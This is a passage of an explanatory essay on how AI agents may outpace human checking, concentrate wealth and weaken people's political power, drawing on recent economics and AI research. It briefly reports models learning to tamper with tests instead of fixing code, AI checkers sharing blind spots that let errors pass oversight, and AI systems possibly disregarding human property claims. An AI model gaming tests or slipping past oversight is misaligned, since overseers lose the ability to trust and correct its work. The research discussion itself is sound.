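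alignment = oversight ÷ (oversight + drift × gap)

Drift measures how quickly agents stray when nobody corrects them. With oversight at 0.2 and drift at 0.1, alignment falls from 0.8 in the middle row of the earlier table to 0.74 in the bottom row, and harm rises from 10 to 18 for every 100 units of agents' work. In the top row harm would be zero, although people leave half of the agents' work unchecked there too. That zero is hard to believe, and it comes only from using the net gap.

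If the harm keeps growing, the paper predicts a hollow economy, in which measured output soars while people get less of what they want and lose control over what machines do. Many of the goods may be worthless, and making them uses up equipment and energy, leaving less for everything else. In "ghost GDP", by contrast, the goods are real but households lack the money to buy them.

How bad this looks depends heavily on the assumption, built into the paper's production formula, that agents' work adds to output only if people can verify it. But much unchecked work is useful. A spelling program that corrects a million emails helps their readers even if nobody checks the corrections. If 95 percent of unchecked work were fine, an economy could leave most of its work unchecked and still be far from hollow.

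The historical examples are also weaker than they look. Catalini and colleagues cite Zillow, a property company that overpaid for houses in 2021 using prices set by an algorithm. But Zillow lost its own money and closed its house-buying business. Mistakes like this are worrying when somebody else bears the loss, or when the loss takes so long to appear that many firms have already copied them.

Catalini and colleagues prove four results within the model:

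1. More compute eventually makes every task worth automating, while experience limits what people can check.
2. Automating the work people learn from reduces experience and with it the share of tasks they can check, unless they practise more.
3. Alignment settles at the level in the formula above, and it decays towards zero if oversight stops while the gap remains.
4. Larger checking budgets, more practice and faster feedback all help people check more, or at least never reduce what they can check.

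The proofs are short, and these results follow almost directly from the formulas the authors chose. The codifier's curse is a remark outside the core model. The paper only sketches how checking markets would develop, how the economy would tip into a hollow state, and what AI checking would do. It estimates none of its quantities from data, so it gives no basis for putting the gap at 5 points rather than 50.

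### AI checking AI

Using AI to check the work gets cheaper as compute grows, so in theory it could close the gap between the work done and the work checked. Catalini and colleagues warn that this produces false confidence, because a checker that resembles the worker will miss the same mistakes. They represent this effect by multiplying drift by a number much larger than one, but they assume that number rather than measuring it.

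Some direct evidence indicates that language models tend to make the same mistakes. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared several hundred models' answers to thousands of multiple-choice questions and measured how often two models chose the same wrong answer when both were wrong. In a set of 71 models, this happened about 60 percent of the time on average, compared with 33 percent if they had picked wrong answers at random. In a set of 349 models answering questions with more options, the figures were 42.3 percent and 12.7 percent.

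Models agreed on wrong answers more often when they came from the same company, and so did more accurate models, even when different companies had built them. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (Goel et al., 2025) also found that more capable models make more similar mistakes. Better models make fewer mistakes, but another good model may miss a larger share of those that remain.

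Suppose a model gets 10 percent of questions wrong, and a second model checks it by answering the same questions, each of which has three wrong options. If the checker also errs on 10 percent of questions and its errors are independent, both models give the same wrong answer about 0.33 percent of the time. But suppose instead that the checker errs on half of the questions the first model got wrong, and picks the same wrong option in 60 percent of those cases. Then 3 percent of all answers are wrong and pass the check, nine times as many. The checker is still useful because it catches 70 percent of the mistakes, but anyone who assumed independent errors would trust it far too much.

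Kim and colleagues saw this effect when they used one model to grade others. The grader overrated models less accurate than itself, because it marked a wrong answer as right whenever it had made the same mistake. It underrated more accurate models, because it sometimes marked their correct answers as wrong.

Asking many models the same question doesn't necessarily give a more accurate answer than asking one. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) found that models that answered wrongly chose the same wrong answer 87 percent of the time on average. A majority vote of 15 models was right on 84.3 percent of the questions, while the best single model was right on 90.5 percent. At least one model had the right answer on 98.4 percent of the questions, but the vote couldn't show which one.

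Multiple-choice tests probably exaggerate how much models' errors overlap. Examiners write wrong options to be tempting, and people fall for the same ones. *LLMs and the Madness of Crowds* (2024) found 160 questions that all 37 of its models got wrong, and on some of these every model chose the same answer. The models may share a blind spot, or the answer key may be wrong. Still, Kim and colleagues cite a comparison on creative tasks in which models' responses resembled one another much more than people's did.

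Even if no single supplier controls the market, decisions can also become concentrated when different AI models make similar judgements. Kim and colleagues simulated firms that used AI to rank applicants for the same kind of job, each interviewing the top quarter. Even when 20 firms each used a randomly chosen model, about 20 percent of applicants got no interview anywhere, compared with about 0.3 percent if the firms had picked applicants at random. Agreement isn't always a fault, since 20 firms with perfect judgement would all reject the same three-quarters of applicants. But if one model misjudges an applicant, the others are more likely to do the same.

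### Where machines check better than people

Some machine checks don't depend on a model's judgment. A proof checker such as Lean is a program that accepts a mathematical proof only if every step follows from fixed rules. It doesn't have to work out the proof itself, so it can't miss an error for the same reasons as the model that wrote it, and it checks the last page of a long proof as reliably as the first. Similarly, a software test can run a new sorting program on a million lists and confirm that each comes out in order, which no person could do by hand.

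Catalini and colleagues call this easy verification and give mathematical proofs and protein folding as examples. People can safely use an answer without understanding how the machine found it, as long as they can easily check the answer.

These checks establish that work is correct, but not that it serves its intended purpose. A proof checker confirms that a proof establishes a formal statement, but a mathematician still has to make sure that the statement captures the original question. Tests cover only what someone thought to test, and an agent may find a way around them. Catalini and colleagues cite a 2025 study by Baker and others in which models learned to tamper with tests instead of fixing the code. The researchers noticed because a second model, reading the first one's written reasoning, caught what the tests had missed, despite the blind spots the two models shared.

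In the paper's model, any check a machine can do reliably, such as running a test, counts as ordinary production, and "verification" means only the checking left for people. This makes human checking a bottleneck partly by definition. The model also relies on an assumption about how much important checking will remain after machines have taken over everything they can do reliably, which is still an open question.

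### What happens in software now

Programmers leave unusually good records of who checked what. On GitHub, a website for sharing code, they propose changes as pull requests, which others can comment on before someone merges them into the project.

*Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) tracked how often people reviewed changes in 2,135 open-source projects, mostly from AI developers. A change counted as reviewed if a person other than its author had formally reviewed it. The review rate for changes without signs of AI stayed at about 80 percent from early 2024 onwards, and the rate for changes with signs of AI was typically about 8 percentage points lower.

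That gap disappeared when the researchers weighted the results by contributor, so it may come from a few very active people. Review fell most sharply among "fleet operators", apparently people who run many agents at once. The share of their changes reviewed by other people fell from about half in early 2024 to below 30 percent. Fleet operators' changes already got less review than average before they used agents, so the decline over time is better evidence of AI's effect than a comparison with other programmers, which would exaggerate it.

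*These Aren't the Reviews You're Looking For* (2026) found even less checking of agent-written changes in popular projects. About 33,600 changes were studied, of which 61 percent had no recorded review, and agents wrote 72 percent of the review comments. Maintainers may have read some of the changes without leaving a comment. *On Autopilot?* (2026) found that most changes people made with AI had no explicit review either. Contributors with little previous stake in the code got these changes approved faster, and with less scrutiny, than core members did. One would expect the opposite if reviewers focused on the riskiest work.

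AI-written code seems to take people more effort to review. *Who Pays the Review Cost?* (2026) cites an analysis of 278,790 review conversations in which people went through 11.8 percent more rounds for AI-generated code than for human-written code. Some projects have responded with rules. According to *Plausible Is Not Enough* (2026), these generally allow AI but require contributors to disclose its use, involve a person and take responsibility for the result.

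Less review has not clearly led to worse code. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He et al., 2026) examined whether code got worse at a company that had told its developers to double their output. Within a week of an AI-labelled change, its author was 5.3 percentage points more likely to submit a bug fix than after other changes. But the author was also 4.8 points more likely to submit a new feature, which suggests that people who use AI are simply busier. After adjusting for this, the difference was 0.3 points, which could easily be chance.

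This is some comfort, but He and colleagues call the result only suggestive, because they couldn't trace fixes to particular faults. They also looked no more than two weeks ahead. A bug that crashes a program usually shows up in that time, but a security flaw may go unnoticed for years. Catalini and colleagues worry most about faults that are slow to appear.

Software may be easier to check than other work done by AI. Programmers have automatic tests, can undo a change and often learn quickly that something broke. Someone who relies on an AI-written pension plan has none of these advantages. If reviewers struggle to keep up even in software, other professions could have more trouble, though they may also adopt AI agents more slowly.

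### How checking could concentrate power

If the economy couldn't grow without human checking, labour's share of income would not have to vanish as it does in Restrepo's model. Catalini and colleagues disagree with Restrepo on this point and expect growth to still need people. But the pay could go to very few of them, and control over what gets approved could become even more concentrated. There are three main reasons.

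**Experts are scarce.** An expert with twice the experience checks a task in half the time, but if she charges three times as much per hour, the check costs 50 percent more. Catalini and colleagues expect the best experts to gather in a few firms that can use their judgement across many agents and insure the results. Everyone else would have to accept unchecked work. This is a conjecture, and the paper's model has no market where such firms compete.

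**Records of past failures are private.** A payments company that has settled years of disputes knows from its records what fraud looks like. A new competitor can buy the same AI model but not those records, so its checks cost more or catch less fraud. The established company then attracts more customers, who bring it more disputes to learn from.

**Insuring outcomes takes capital.** In February 2026, the voice-AI company ElevenLabs launched an insured agent after outside testers had measured its risks, according to Catalini and colleagues. Insurance works best when failures are independent. Suppose 10,000 customers each face a 1 percent chance of losing 1,000. If their losses are independent, the insurer will pay about 100 claims, worth 100,000, and rarely many more. If they all use the same model and would all fail together, the expected loss is still 100,000, but the insurer has a 1 percent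 chance of owing 10 million. Only a firm with very large reserves can promise to pay that, so large insurers have an advantage when customers share the same risk.

A company with all of these advantages would earn high profits and could also withhold approval, like the clerk who refuses to release a payment. If hospitals can't use an AI system without insurance and only two firms sell that insurance, those two firms decide which systems hospitals can use.

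Reliable machine checks would weaken the experts' position, but their power might only move to whoever owns the checking systems. Free, widely available tools like proof checkers are the exception, because anyone can run them. Catalini and colleagues hope for a similar effect from AI models whose weights, the numbers that determine their behaviour, are public. Outsiders can then test the models instead of taking the developer's word. They acknowledge that public weights also help people who want to misuse the models.

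### Liability and shared records

Catalini and colleagues want firms to pay for the damage their agents do. Firms whose agents act with enough autonomy would have to hold insurance or capital in proportion to how widely they use the agents and how much harm the agents could do. In the earlier example, a firm that had to cover more than half of the damage would gain by checking, because its expected loss without the check would exceed the check's cost of 5.

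Insurers can't price a risk they know nothing about, so the paper recommends that governments require standard incident reports and records of what agents did, in a form outsiders can audit. Even with these records, the paper acknowledges that private insurers may be unable to cover the widest harms from very advanced systems. Liability also does little about damage that appears after the firm responsible has closed, unless the firm had to set money aside beforehand.

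Liability on its own could make concentration worse. A large bank can hold reserves against its agents' mistakes, but a start-up may not be able to, so a strict rule may leave customers with safer products from fewer suppliers. Catalini and colleagues expect start-ups to depend on established, regulated companies to carry the risk.

Their other main proposal, which pushes in the opposite direction, is for governments to treat the means of checking as public goods, which private firms provide too little of because others benefit without paying. These would include public registries of how AI-made decisions turned out, shared libraries of rare failures, open tests and paid independent testers. Governments would also pay for simulators in which people can practise. If one hospital's AI misread a certain kind of scan, every other hospital could test for the same fault, and a new supplier could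 learn from other suppliers' failures.

The paper recommends blockchains for keeping such records and passing on warnings without exposing private data. A tamper-proof log can establish which model produced a design and who approved it, but not whether that person understood the design or even read it.

Firms have good reasons to resist sharing their failure records, which help keep competitors out and could invite lawsuits if published. Stricter liability would give firms more reason to fear lawsuits unless the law protected those that report honestly. Governments would also need people who can tell a serious report from a harmless one, and would have to compete with insurers to hire them.

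## Who would own the machines, and how fast ownership could concentrate

If everyone owned an equal share of the machines, machines could do nearly all the working, buying and checking without making anyone richer than anyone else. So even if wages become a small share of income (the first premise), it doesn't follow that few people receive the income from machines (the fourth). That depends on who owns capital now and how fast the owners' fortunes would grow compared with other people's.

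### One labour share, two distributions

In an earlier example, 100 people each earned a wage of 1 and machines brought in another 900, so labour's share of income was 10 percent. Suppose that in one such economy everyone owns an equal part of the machines. In another, people own the machines in the same proportions as American households owned publicly traded shares in 2023. That year, the richest 1 percent held 54 percent of the shares, the next 9 percent held 39 percent, the next 40 percent held 6 percent, and the poorest half held 1 percent.

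| Income per person | Equal ownership | Ownership like US shares |
|---|---|---|
| Richest person | 10 | 487 |
| Next 9 people | 10 | 40 |
| Next 40 people | 10 | 2.35 |
| Poorest 50 people | 10 | 1.18 |

The Gini coefficient measures inequality on a scale from 0, when everyone has the same income, to 1, when one person has all of it. It is 0 in the equal economy and about 0.81 in the other. The highest figure on record for any country is 0.63, for South Africa in 2014, according to *Capital in the 22nd Century*, which is also the source of the share ownership figures above. Philip Trammell, an economist at the research organisation Epoch, and Dwarkesh Patel, a podcast host, published the essay in December 2025, and several economists have replied to it.

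American wealth is less unequal than share ownership, with a Gini coefficient of about 0.75 compared with more than 0.9, partly because many people own homes. Real estate makes up about half of what the poorest half of Americans own, but Trammell and Patel doubt that homes will help their owners much. An ordinary house contributes nothing to making chips, robots or energy. Very rich people might bid for the most beautiful beaches, but they are unlikely to bid for family houses around Kansas City. About a quarter of Americans have no wealth or owe more than they own.

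### Why accumulation used to limit itself

The economist Thomas Piketty argued in 2013 that wealth tends to concentrate over generations, because rich people save more and earn higher returns, until a war or a spendthrift heir interrupts this. Trammell and Patel think he was wrong about the past because, as long as machines need workers, adding machines lowers what each machine earns and raises what workers earn.

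Suppose owners have 100 machines that each earn 1 a year, and they double the number. If there aren't enough workers to run the new machines, each machine's earnings might fall to 0.40. The owners' income then drops from 100 to 80, while wages rise because firms compete for workers. But if the machines need no workers and each still earns 1, the owners' income doubles to 200 and wages don't rise.

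The evidence mostly supports this view of the past. Capital's share of income in rich countries has moved between about 20 and 40 percent, even though these countries have built up far more capital per worker. Trammell and Patel also cite a review of 2,419 estimates from 77 studies, which found that in the US, at least, firms can't easily replace labour with capital (the elasticity of substitution is low). They expect advanced AI and robotics to make this easier, and then Piketty would be right after all. That prediction, like Restrepo's, assumes that machines will be able to do practically everything, or offer substitutes that people accept.

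### How differences in saving compound

Suppose Anna and Ben start with equal fortunes that earn 10 percent a year. Anna reinvests nine tenths of her income, so her fortune grows by 9 percent a year. Ben reinvests half, so his grows by 5 percent. After 50 years Anna has about 6.5 times as much as Ben. The table also shows what would happen if they earned only 8 percent.

| Return | Part reinvested | Yearly growth | Fortune after 50 years (start = 1) |
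|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | Nine tenths | 9% | 74.4 |
| 10% | Half | 5% | 11.5 |
| 8% | Nine tenths | 7.2% | 32.3 |
| 8% | Half | 4% | 7.1 |

A return two percentage points lower more than halves the thrifty saver's final fortune. A person with both the lower return and the lower saving rate ends up with less than a tenth of what Anna has.

Higher returns widen the gap faster. Trammell and Patel expect interest rates in a fully automated economy to be many times higher than 5 percent. If Anna and Ben both earned 30 percent, after 19 years she would be 6.5 times as rich as him.

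These fortunes matter so much because the return stays the same however much people save. While machines still need workers, Anna's saving would help push the return down and wages up. She would still end up richer than Ben, but neither would become as rich relative to people who live on wages.

Ben spends five times as much as Anna at first, and her spending doesn't overtake his for 44 years. For decades, anyone who looked only at spending would think Ben was richer. In *Dos Capital*, the blogger thezvi reports the economist Tom Holden's argument that we should care about unequal consumption rather than unequal wealth. By that standard, a billionaire who lives modestly and reinvests the rest does little harm. But she still chooses where the money goes, and her fortune gives her influence whether or not she spends it on herself.

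People also differ in how much risk they take. Suppose an investment doubles the stake in half of all years and loses 60 percent of it in the others. It gains 20 percent a year on average, but someone who puts in everything and has one good and one bad year ends up with 20 percent less than before. Someone who puts in a third of their money each year ends up about 7 percent ahead over the same two years. The Kelly rule, a formula for choosing how much to invest, gives exactly a third in this case. Trammell and Patel argue that if everyone saves equally and has access to the same investments, nearly all wealth will eventually belong to people who invest roughly by this rule, because more cautious people fall behind and bolder ones go bust.

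### Private companies, heirs and poorer countries

Large investors often earn higher returns than small ones. Piketty found this pattern among American university endowments between 1980 and 2010, and attributed it to the largest endowments having better managers and a wider choice of investments. AI advisers could make good management cheap, but richer clients could still get better results by paying for more of it, much as people with stronger agents got better prices in Anthropic's trading experiment.

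Small savers also can't buy everything that large investors can. New companies often grow fastest while they are private, when only founders, early employees and big investors can own a stake. According to Trammell and Patel, private firms' share of US corporate capital rose from 8 percent in 2000 to 19 percent by the time they wrote. One reason is that more of a company's value now lies in technology it keeps secret. Outsiders can't easily judge what such a company is worth, and publishing the details would destroy some of its value. And if a few people came to own almost everything, companies would gain little from raising money from everyone else.

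Trammell sounded less worried in a 2026 interview with Patel. He said that, leaving out the smallest US companies, private companies make up well under 20 percent of total market value, and that OpenAI and Anthropic would probably go public fairly soon. His best guess was that investing in the whole economy would keep getting easier. If so, the gap in returns may stay small, but a small gap would not help the 42 percent of Americans who owned no shares in 2022.

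New entrepreneurs have also kept old fortunes from taking over the whole economy. Trammell and Patel expect this to end once software that investors already own does the work of entrepreneurs.

Inheritance would matter much more too. Many people now save from their wages when they are young and live on the savings when they are old, so each generation partly starts afresh. If nearly all income came from capital, children's wealth would depend on how much their parents own and pass on, and how many siblings share it. Dividing an estate among children would reduce each fortune only temporarily. At 9 percent a year, a fortune grows about 13-fold in 30 years, so three children who split it equally would each get more than four times what their parent started with.

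Family trusts can already prevent heirs from spending an inheritance quickly, and Trammell and Patel expect rich people to use such arrangements more. American foundations generally have to spend at least 5 percent of their assets every year, but that would do little to slow the growth of a foundation whose assets earn 30 percent a year. A family that did spend its fortune would have almost no way to earn it back.

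Poorer countries face a similar problem. For about 75 years they have on average grown faster than rich ones, because they could import machines and methods that made their workers much more productive. If machines no longer need workers, investors have little reason to prefer a country with many people looking for jobs. Trammell and Patel conclude that income per person would then stay roughly in proportion to the capital per person each country began with. A country that began with a tenth as much capital per person as the US would continue to have about a tenth as much income per person.

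Natural resources would help some countries. American firms are building data centres in the Gulf states because of the oil. But natural resources bring in only about 5 percent of world income, and foreigners own many of the resources in poorer countries, including about half of South Africa's. Alex Imas, an economist at the University of Chicago who also works for Google DeepMind, told Patel that cheap AI might instead let poorer countries skip a stage of development, as Nigeria did with mobile banking. That would raise their incomes, but they would still have to pay whoever owns the machines.

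### Whether capital's share has to approach 100 percent

Albrecht (2026), in *Will AI Prove Piketty Right?*, accepts that AI could greatly raise capital's share of income but disputes that the share must approach 100 percent. That would require either machines that replace people perfectly in everything or capital that keeps growing faster than the workforce without ever levelling off.

Brian Albrecht, also an economist, thinks the way AI equipment loses value could stop this growth. Suppose an investor buys a machine for 100. A year later, better machines exist, so hers is worth only 70. If she also wants 3 for waiting instead of spending the money, the machine has to earn 33 in that year. Once there are so many machines that another would earn only 30, investors stop adding more. Capital's share might then settle at 60, 70 or 80 percent.

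But obsolescence is a weaker limit than the 33 percent suggests. The old machine loses value because a new one does the same work for less money, and the cheaper machine doesn't have to earn as much to be worth building. If the investor can buy the same machine for 70 next year, it has to earn only about 23 to give her the same 33 percent. After five years of such price cuts, it has to earn about 5.5. A shortage of land or energy, which Albrecht also mentions, would be a stronger limit, because better machines don't automatically make land cheaper.

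Albrecht acknowledges that he uses capital's share of income as a stand-in for inequality, which limits what his reply can show about ownership. In the economy with American share ownership, if everyone earned the same wage, raising labour's share of income from 10 to 30 percent would reduce the richest tenth's share from 85 to 68 percent, which would still be extremely unequal.

Trammell drew a similar distinction in Forethought's *Is labor a luxury in the long run?* (2026). He still expects labour's share to fall towards zero, but he points out that settling just below 5 percent instead wouldn't make much difference.

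The two sides also have different periods in mind. Albrecht cares most about the decades in which people still do much of the work, and he objects to basing policy for those decades on a model of their end point. He has a good case, because compounding takes time and the return on capital may not stay high while machines still depend on workers.

### Competition, spending and land

Tyler Cowen, an economist at George Mason University, thinks the owners of capital will almost certainly not keep most of the returns, because competition and falling prices will pass them on to others. In Marginal Revolution's *Taxation in a strong AI world* (2026), he imagines a villain who can make the whole world's output with one watt of power. The villain makes no profit if he hoards it all, so to earn anything he has to set prices that other people can pay.

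Trammell and Patel note that railway companies captured much less of the growth that railways made possible than did the people who used them to trade goods, and they expect something similar for AI developers. But the gains may go to other owners, such as companies whose land or equipment becomes more useful.

Low prices also help people in proportion to what they have to spend. If all prices halve, someone with an income can buy twice as much, but someone with no money still can't buy anything. Competition removes only the extra profit a firm makes by keeping rivals out. In Restrepo's model every market is competitive, yet nearly all income goes to the owners of compute because there is so much of it.

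Imas raised a different objection, that rich people die, spend their money and eventually have enough. He reminded Patel that the great industrialists of the past built libraries. Many people want wealth for the admiration it brings, and they have to spend some of it to be admired.

Trammell answered that a few exceptions would be enough. If most rich people spend freely but two compete to own the most, those two will eventually own most of the capital. Some might save to spread a religion, to live longer or to fund vast charities. Such people have always existed, but they died, and their heirs or foundations spent the money. Longer lives and stricter trusts could prevent that spending.

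High returns also weaken the objection about heirs. An heir with a billion dollars that earns 10 percent has to spend more than $100 million a year before the fortune shrinks. Ben, who spends half his income, still ends up 11.5 times as rich as he started. But careless heirs can lose a fortune through bad investments, and nobody knows whether AI advisers would prevent that or whether the heirs would listen to them. Patel estimates that the Rockefellers' heirs would be trillionaires by now if their wealth had kept pace with the economy. He thinks they aren't partly because nobody could simply buy a piece of the whole market before index funds existed.

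Land may be the scarcest asset. Cowen expects good homes in good locations to become extremely valuable, which would benefit many people who are not investors in AI. Trammell and Patel reply that most land is cheap. The median American house costs about $411,000, which would buy more than 400 acres of pasture in Montana. A city house is valuable mainly because other people live and work nearby, and living near them may matter less when machines do the work.

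They also point out that natural resources earn 5 percent of world income, a share that shows few signs of rising. But that figure comes from economies in which workers are scarce, so it can't show what land will earn when machines are plentiful. Trammell and Patel themselves expect the resource share to approach 100 percent if solar panels and robot factories eventually cover the world. Landowners would then receive almost all income, as in Korinek's model, and owning land would matter more than owning machines.

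All of these arguments assume that people keep their property. thezvi thinks this is the least believable part. AI systems that invest better than any human would end up with the capital if the law let them own it, and even if the law didn't, they might not respect human claims. If he is right, the differences between Anna and Ben would hardly matter.

### Market power among AI suppliers

Wealth can be concentrated even when no company dominates its market, as in the earlier example with ten equal firms. Conversely, everyone could own part of a monopoly. Trammell told Patel that an AI company far ahead of its rivals could still have widely held shares. Its profits would then reach many people, though the company would control the technology.

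The suppliers form a long chain. ASML, a Dutch company, makes machines that chip factories need. Factories in Taiwan make the processors, and Korean firms such as SK Hynix make the fast memory that goes with them. Cloud companies rent out the finished computers, and AI developers use them to train and run models. A firm anywhere along the chain can gain power over the others if they have no alternative to it.

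Market shares measure that power imperfectly. Suppose a developer sells 10 units of AI work for 9 each, while people get 90 units at a cost of about 0.11 each from open models, whose weights anyone can download. The developer then has 90 percent of the spending but 10 percent of the use. Chip sales leave out chips that a company designs and makes for its own data centres. Two cloud companies that look like rivals may both depend on the same chip supplier.

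A large market share today may not last, either. According to Forethought, the original Coca-Cola's share of US soda sales fell from more than half in 1940 to less than a fifth now. Rivals couldn't sell the same drink, so they invented different ones. AI developers could likewise take customers from a leading model by building models that do some jobs better or more cheaply, even if they don't match it at everything.

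Competition should also lower the price of any given ability. Estimates cited by Thompson and colleagues imply that better algorithms greatly reduced the computing power needed for a language model of a given quality. But the price of computing time doesn't have to fall. Patel said in 2026 that renting an H100, one of Nvidia's AI chips, cost more than it had three years earlier, even though newer chips were much better. His explanation, that an hour on the chip is worth more when a better model runs on it, is plausible, but he gave no price series, and a temporary shortage could have the same effect.

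A chip's rent can rise while the price of the work it does falls. If the rent rises by 20 percent and better software lets the chip do ten times as much work, the price of each piece of work falls by 88 percent. Customers and the chip's owner both gain, but the model's developer may earn little if other developers have equally good software. For most of the history of computing, the value of computation fell instead of rising. Trammell describes Moore's law, the long decline in the price of computing, as that value halving every 18 months. The economist Chad Jones has found that computing's share of total spending has fallen, even though the number of transistors in the world has grown more than a trillionfold.

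### What a short lead is worth

Imas compares AI with electricity and social media. Everyone depends on the local power company, but most of the benefit of electricity went to the people who used it, and nobody thinks of the power company as running the country. With social media, the platforms kept much of the profit. Whether AI will be more like electricity or social media depends partly on how far open models lag behind the best closed ones. Imas told Patel that if the lag is six or nine months, which he assumed rather than measured, everyone will soon have whatever the leading company has.

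Suppose a model costs 20 to train and brings in 5 a month until an equally good open model appears. With a six-month lead, the developer takes in 30 and makes a profit of 10, but with a three-month lead it takes in 15 and loses 5. Sales are large in both cases, but the developer has to keep spending because it must train another model before the open one arrives.

The same company could still stay in front for decades if the money it earns from each lead funds the next. A six-month lead also matters more when models improve quickly. If the leader's models and the open models both improve by 10 percent a month, a six-month lead means the leader's models are always about 77 percent better. If the leader uses its models to speed up its research and improves by 20 percent a month, while the open models continue at 10, its models will be about five times as good as the open ones after a year.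 So the average lag in past years would be a poor guide to the leader's advantage once AI does a large part of the research.

A model that learns on the job could also concentrate ownership, because more customers would give it more experience, which would make it better and attract more customers. A payments company with private records of past fraud has the same kind of advantage. Open models don't protect against this unless someone collects and shares comparable experience.

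Running a free model also takes computers that cost money. If a few companies owned most of the chips and power plants, anyone could download the best model, but only those companies could run a million copies of it. They could favour their own services or refuse to serve a competitor. Patents and trade secrets can also help large sellers keep rivals out, and a firm with high profits can buy promising rivals before they become a threat. A good test of whether a company has this sort of control is whether customers can go elsewhere when it raises prices or refuses to serve them, and whether a new supplier could get the chips, power and data to compete. A long record of high sales does not prove it.

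Trammell warned that greater competition would make it harder for companies to slow down when a model looks dangerous, because rivals would be close behind them. He would prefer a few leading firms with many shareholders. Patel thinks the risk is worth accepting so that AI becomes as hard to monopolise as electricity.

Wide shareholding would spread the profits, but not necessarily control over how companies use their money. Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's controlling shareholder, could have the company pay out its wealth in dividends, as Patel pointed out, but he prefers to build more data centres. Someone who owns Meta shares through a pension fund gets part of the profits but has no real say in that choice.

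## Why people who are not needed economically could lose political power

A person whose pension fund owns Meta shares can't tell the company what to build, but she can vote for politicians who will tax or regulate it. The fifth premise of the argument about concentrated power is that people would lose this influence too once the economy no longer needed them. Kulveit and colleagues argue for this in detail. By disempowerment they mean that people can no longer meaningfully command resources or influence outcomes.

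### Why institutions serve people at all

Kulveit and colleagues see two reasons why governments and markets often give people some of what they want. People control these institutions explicitly when they vote, go on strike or boycott a company. The institutions also depend on people to function. A government needs citizens to pay taxes, staff its offices and fight its wars, so even a dictator has some reason to keep them healthy, educated and fairly content.

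Kulveit and colleagues think a state's dependence on its people may matter more than their explicit control over it, although this dependence is easy to overlook because no state has ever run without people. They cite the historian Charles Tilly, who argued that rulers became more responsive because they relied on their subjects for taxes and soldiers. They also point to South Korea and Taiwan, where autocratic governments invested in education and the rule of law. Both became democracies after two generations.

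If AI systems can do the work, governments and firms have less reason to look after people. People are also less able to influence them deliberately, because employers can easily replace strikers, and shoppers without wages have little to spend. This can happen without anyone plotting against the public, as long as each firm and ministry chooses whichever system is cheaper or more capable.

Finally, a loss of influence in one area spreads to others. Companies that earn more from AI can spend more on lobbying for favourable laws and on changing public opinion, as tobacco companies did for decades. Culture could change as well. Until now, ideas have needed people to spread them, so a movement that ruined its followers eventually ran out of people. That limit would disappear if AI systems could keep such a movement going.

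Protecting people's economic position can also weaken their political position. Suppose a government taxes AI companies and pays everyone a comfortable income. People can still buy things, but they now depend on the government for nearly everything, and it no longer needs their taxes.

### Relative and absolute disempowerment

In relative disempowerment, people stay well off but lose influence. Suppose output grows from 100 to 1,000 while household consumption grows from 70 to 140. Consumption has doubled, but its share of output has fallen from 70 to 14 percent. Kulveit and colleagues imagine most of the rest going into vast computing projects whose purpose no human understands. They compare this to the situation of Indigenous peoples in North America, whose artists have better tools and larger audiences than ever, but whose cultures have little influence over the countries they live in.

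In absolute disempowerment, people can't meet their basic needs. In the same example, if the price of everything households buy tripled, their 140 would buy less than the original 70 did. Absolute disempowerment could happen if AI systems outbid people for land and energy, or if firms stopped making necessities for customers with so little money. Some things might still be cheap, so a person could have unlimited entertainment in virtual worlds but be unable to heat her flat.

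Proposals to give people money deal mainly with material needs. In *Maybe job displacement is an extreme risk*, jesswhittles points out that a basic income would let people without jobs buy what they need, but that making sure they have power is a very different problem.

### Power for a few people, or for nobody

The power that most people lose could go to a few others. A president or the head of a company might command AI systems that do exactly as they are told, and then no longer need anyone else's cooperation.

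Political power could also end up with nobody. Kulveit and colleagues describe politicians who still vote on every law but rely on AI systems to propose and draft the laws and to explain what existing ones mean. In this case, both citizens and politicians have lost control. As with companies that buy for themselves, the test of control is whether any person can still change what the system does.

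More obedient AI would help prevent machines from escaping human control, but it could make it easier for someone to seize power, because an obedient system strengthens whoever gives it orders. Such a seizure can also lead to a loss of control over the machines, since someone who used them instead of soldiers has few people to turn to if they later stop obeying.

### Taxes and strikes

Being needed helps people politically when they can withhold something, such as taxes, work or obedience, but it doesn't guarantee them power. Cotton planters in the American South depended on enslaved people for their income and gave them no rights, because the planters could force them to work.

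Matthew Butterick, a lawyer who represents plaintiffs in several AI cases, argues that citizens who lose economic relevance also lose political relevance. Governments currently get most of their money from people who work. In *Extinction-level capitalism*, Butterick reports that income taxes made up 48 percent of the US government's revenue in 2023 and payroll taxes 36 percent, though some of the income tax falls on dividends and other capital income.

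Suppose a school costs the government 10 and raises its pupils' lifetime earnings by 40. At a tax rate of 30 percent, the government gets 12 back. If AI reduces the gain in earnings to 10, the government gets back only 3. A government that cared only about revenue would then close the school, while one that had to face the parents at the next election might keep it open. Losing the tax revenue removes one reason for a government to serve people, and the effect depends on how strong its other reasons are.

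Relying on AI companies instead of workers for tax revenue also changes whose goodwill the government needs. Tax collection now works because millions of people mostly comply without force. If five AI companies paid most of the tax, the government would have to worry about one of them moving abroad.

A strike puts less pressure on a firm that can replace some of the strikers' work with machines. Suppose a firm sells 100 a day, pays 60 in wages and keeps 40 as profit. A strike that stops production costs it the full 40 a day. Now suppose the firm can rent machines for 40 a day that keep 70 percent of sales going. It still makes 30 a day during the strike, so it loses only 10, while the strikers lose 60 in wages either way. They would have to strike four times as long to cost the firm as much, and they can't hold out that long. If the machines become cheap enough, the firm will stop employing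 the workers altogether.

Workers have used strikes to win political rights as well as pay. In 1893, Belgium's parliament gave all adult men the vote after a general strike, although richer and better educated men got extra votes. People without jobs can't strike, so they can't pressure a parliament this way. The few workers whom machines still couldn't replace, such as those who maintain power lines, might have more leverage than ever, but they could use it to win higher pay for themselves instead of rights for everyone.

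### The threat of revolt

People without work can still riot. The economists Daron Acemoglu and James Robinson modelled when this threat makes elites give way in *Economic Origins of Dictatorship and Democracy* (2006). In the simplest version, a revolt always succeeds, but it destroys part of the economy, and the poor divide what remains. They gain from revolting if:

elite's share of income > share of the economy that a revolt destroys

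When elites face a serious threat of revolt, they have to make concessions or use force. A promise of higher benefits may not be enough, because elites could break it once the unrest ends. Giving people the vote is more credible, since voters can keep demanding their share afterwards.

AI could make revolt more tempting and also less likely to succeed. The last row of the table shows both effects by adding a chance that the revolt fails and leaves the poor with nothing. Total income is 100, and a revolt destroys half of it.

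| | Elite's income | Poor people's income | What the poor can expect from revolt | Concession needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
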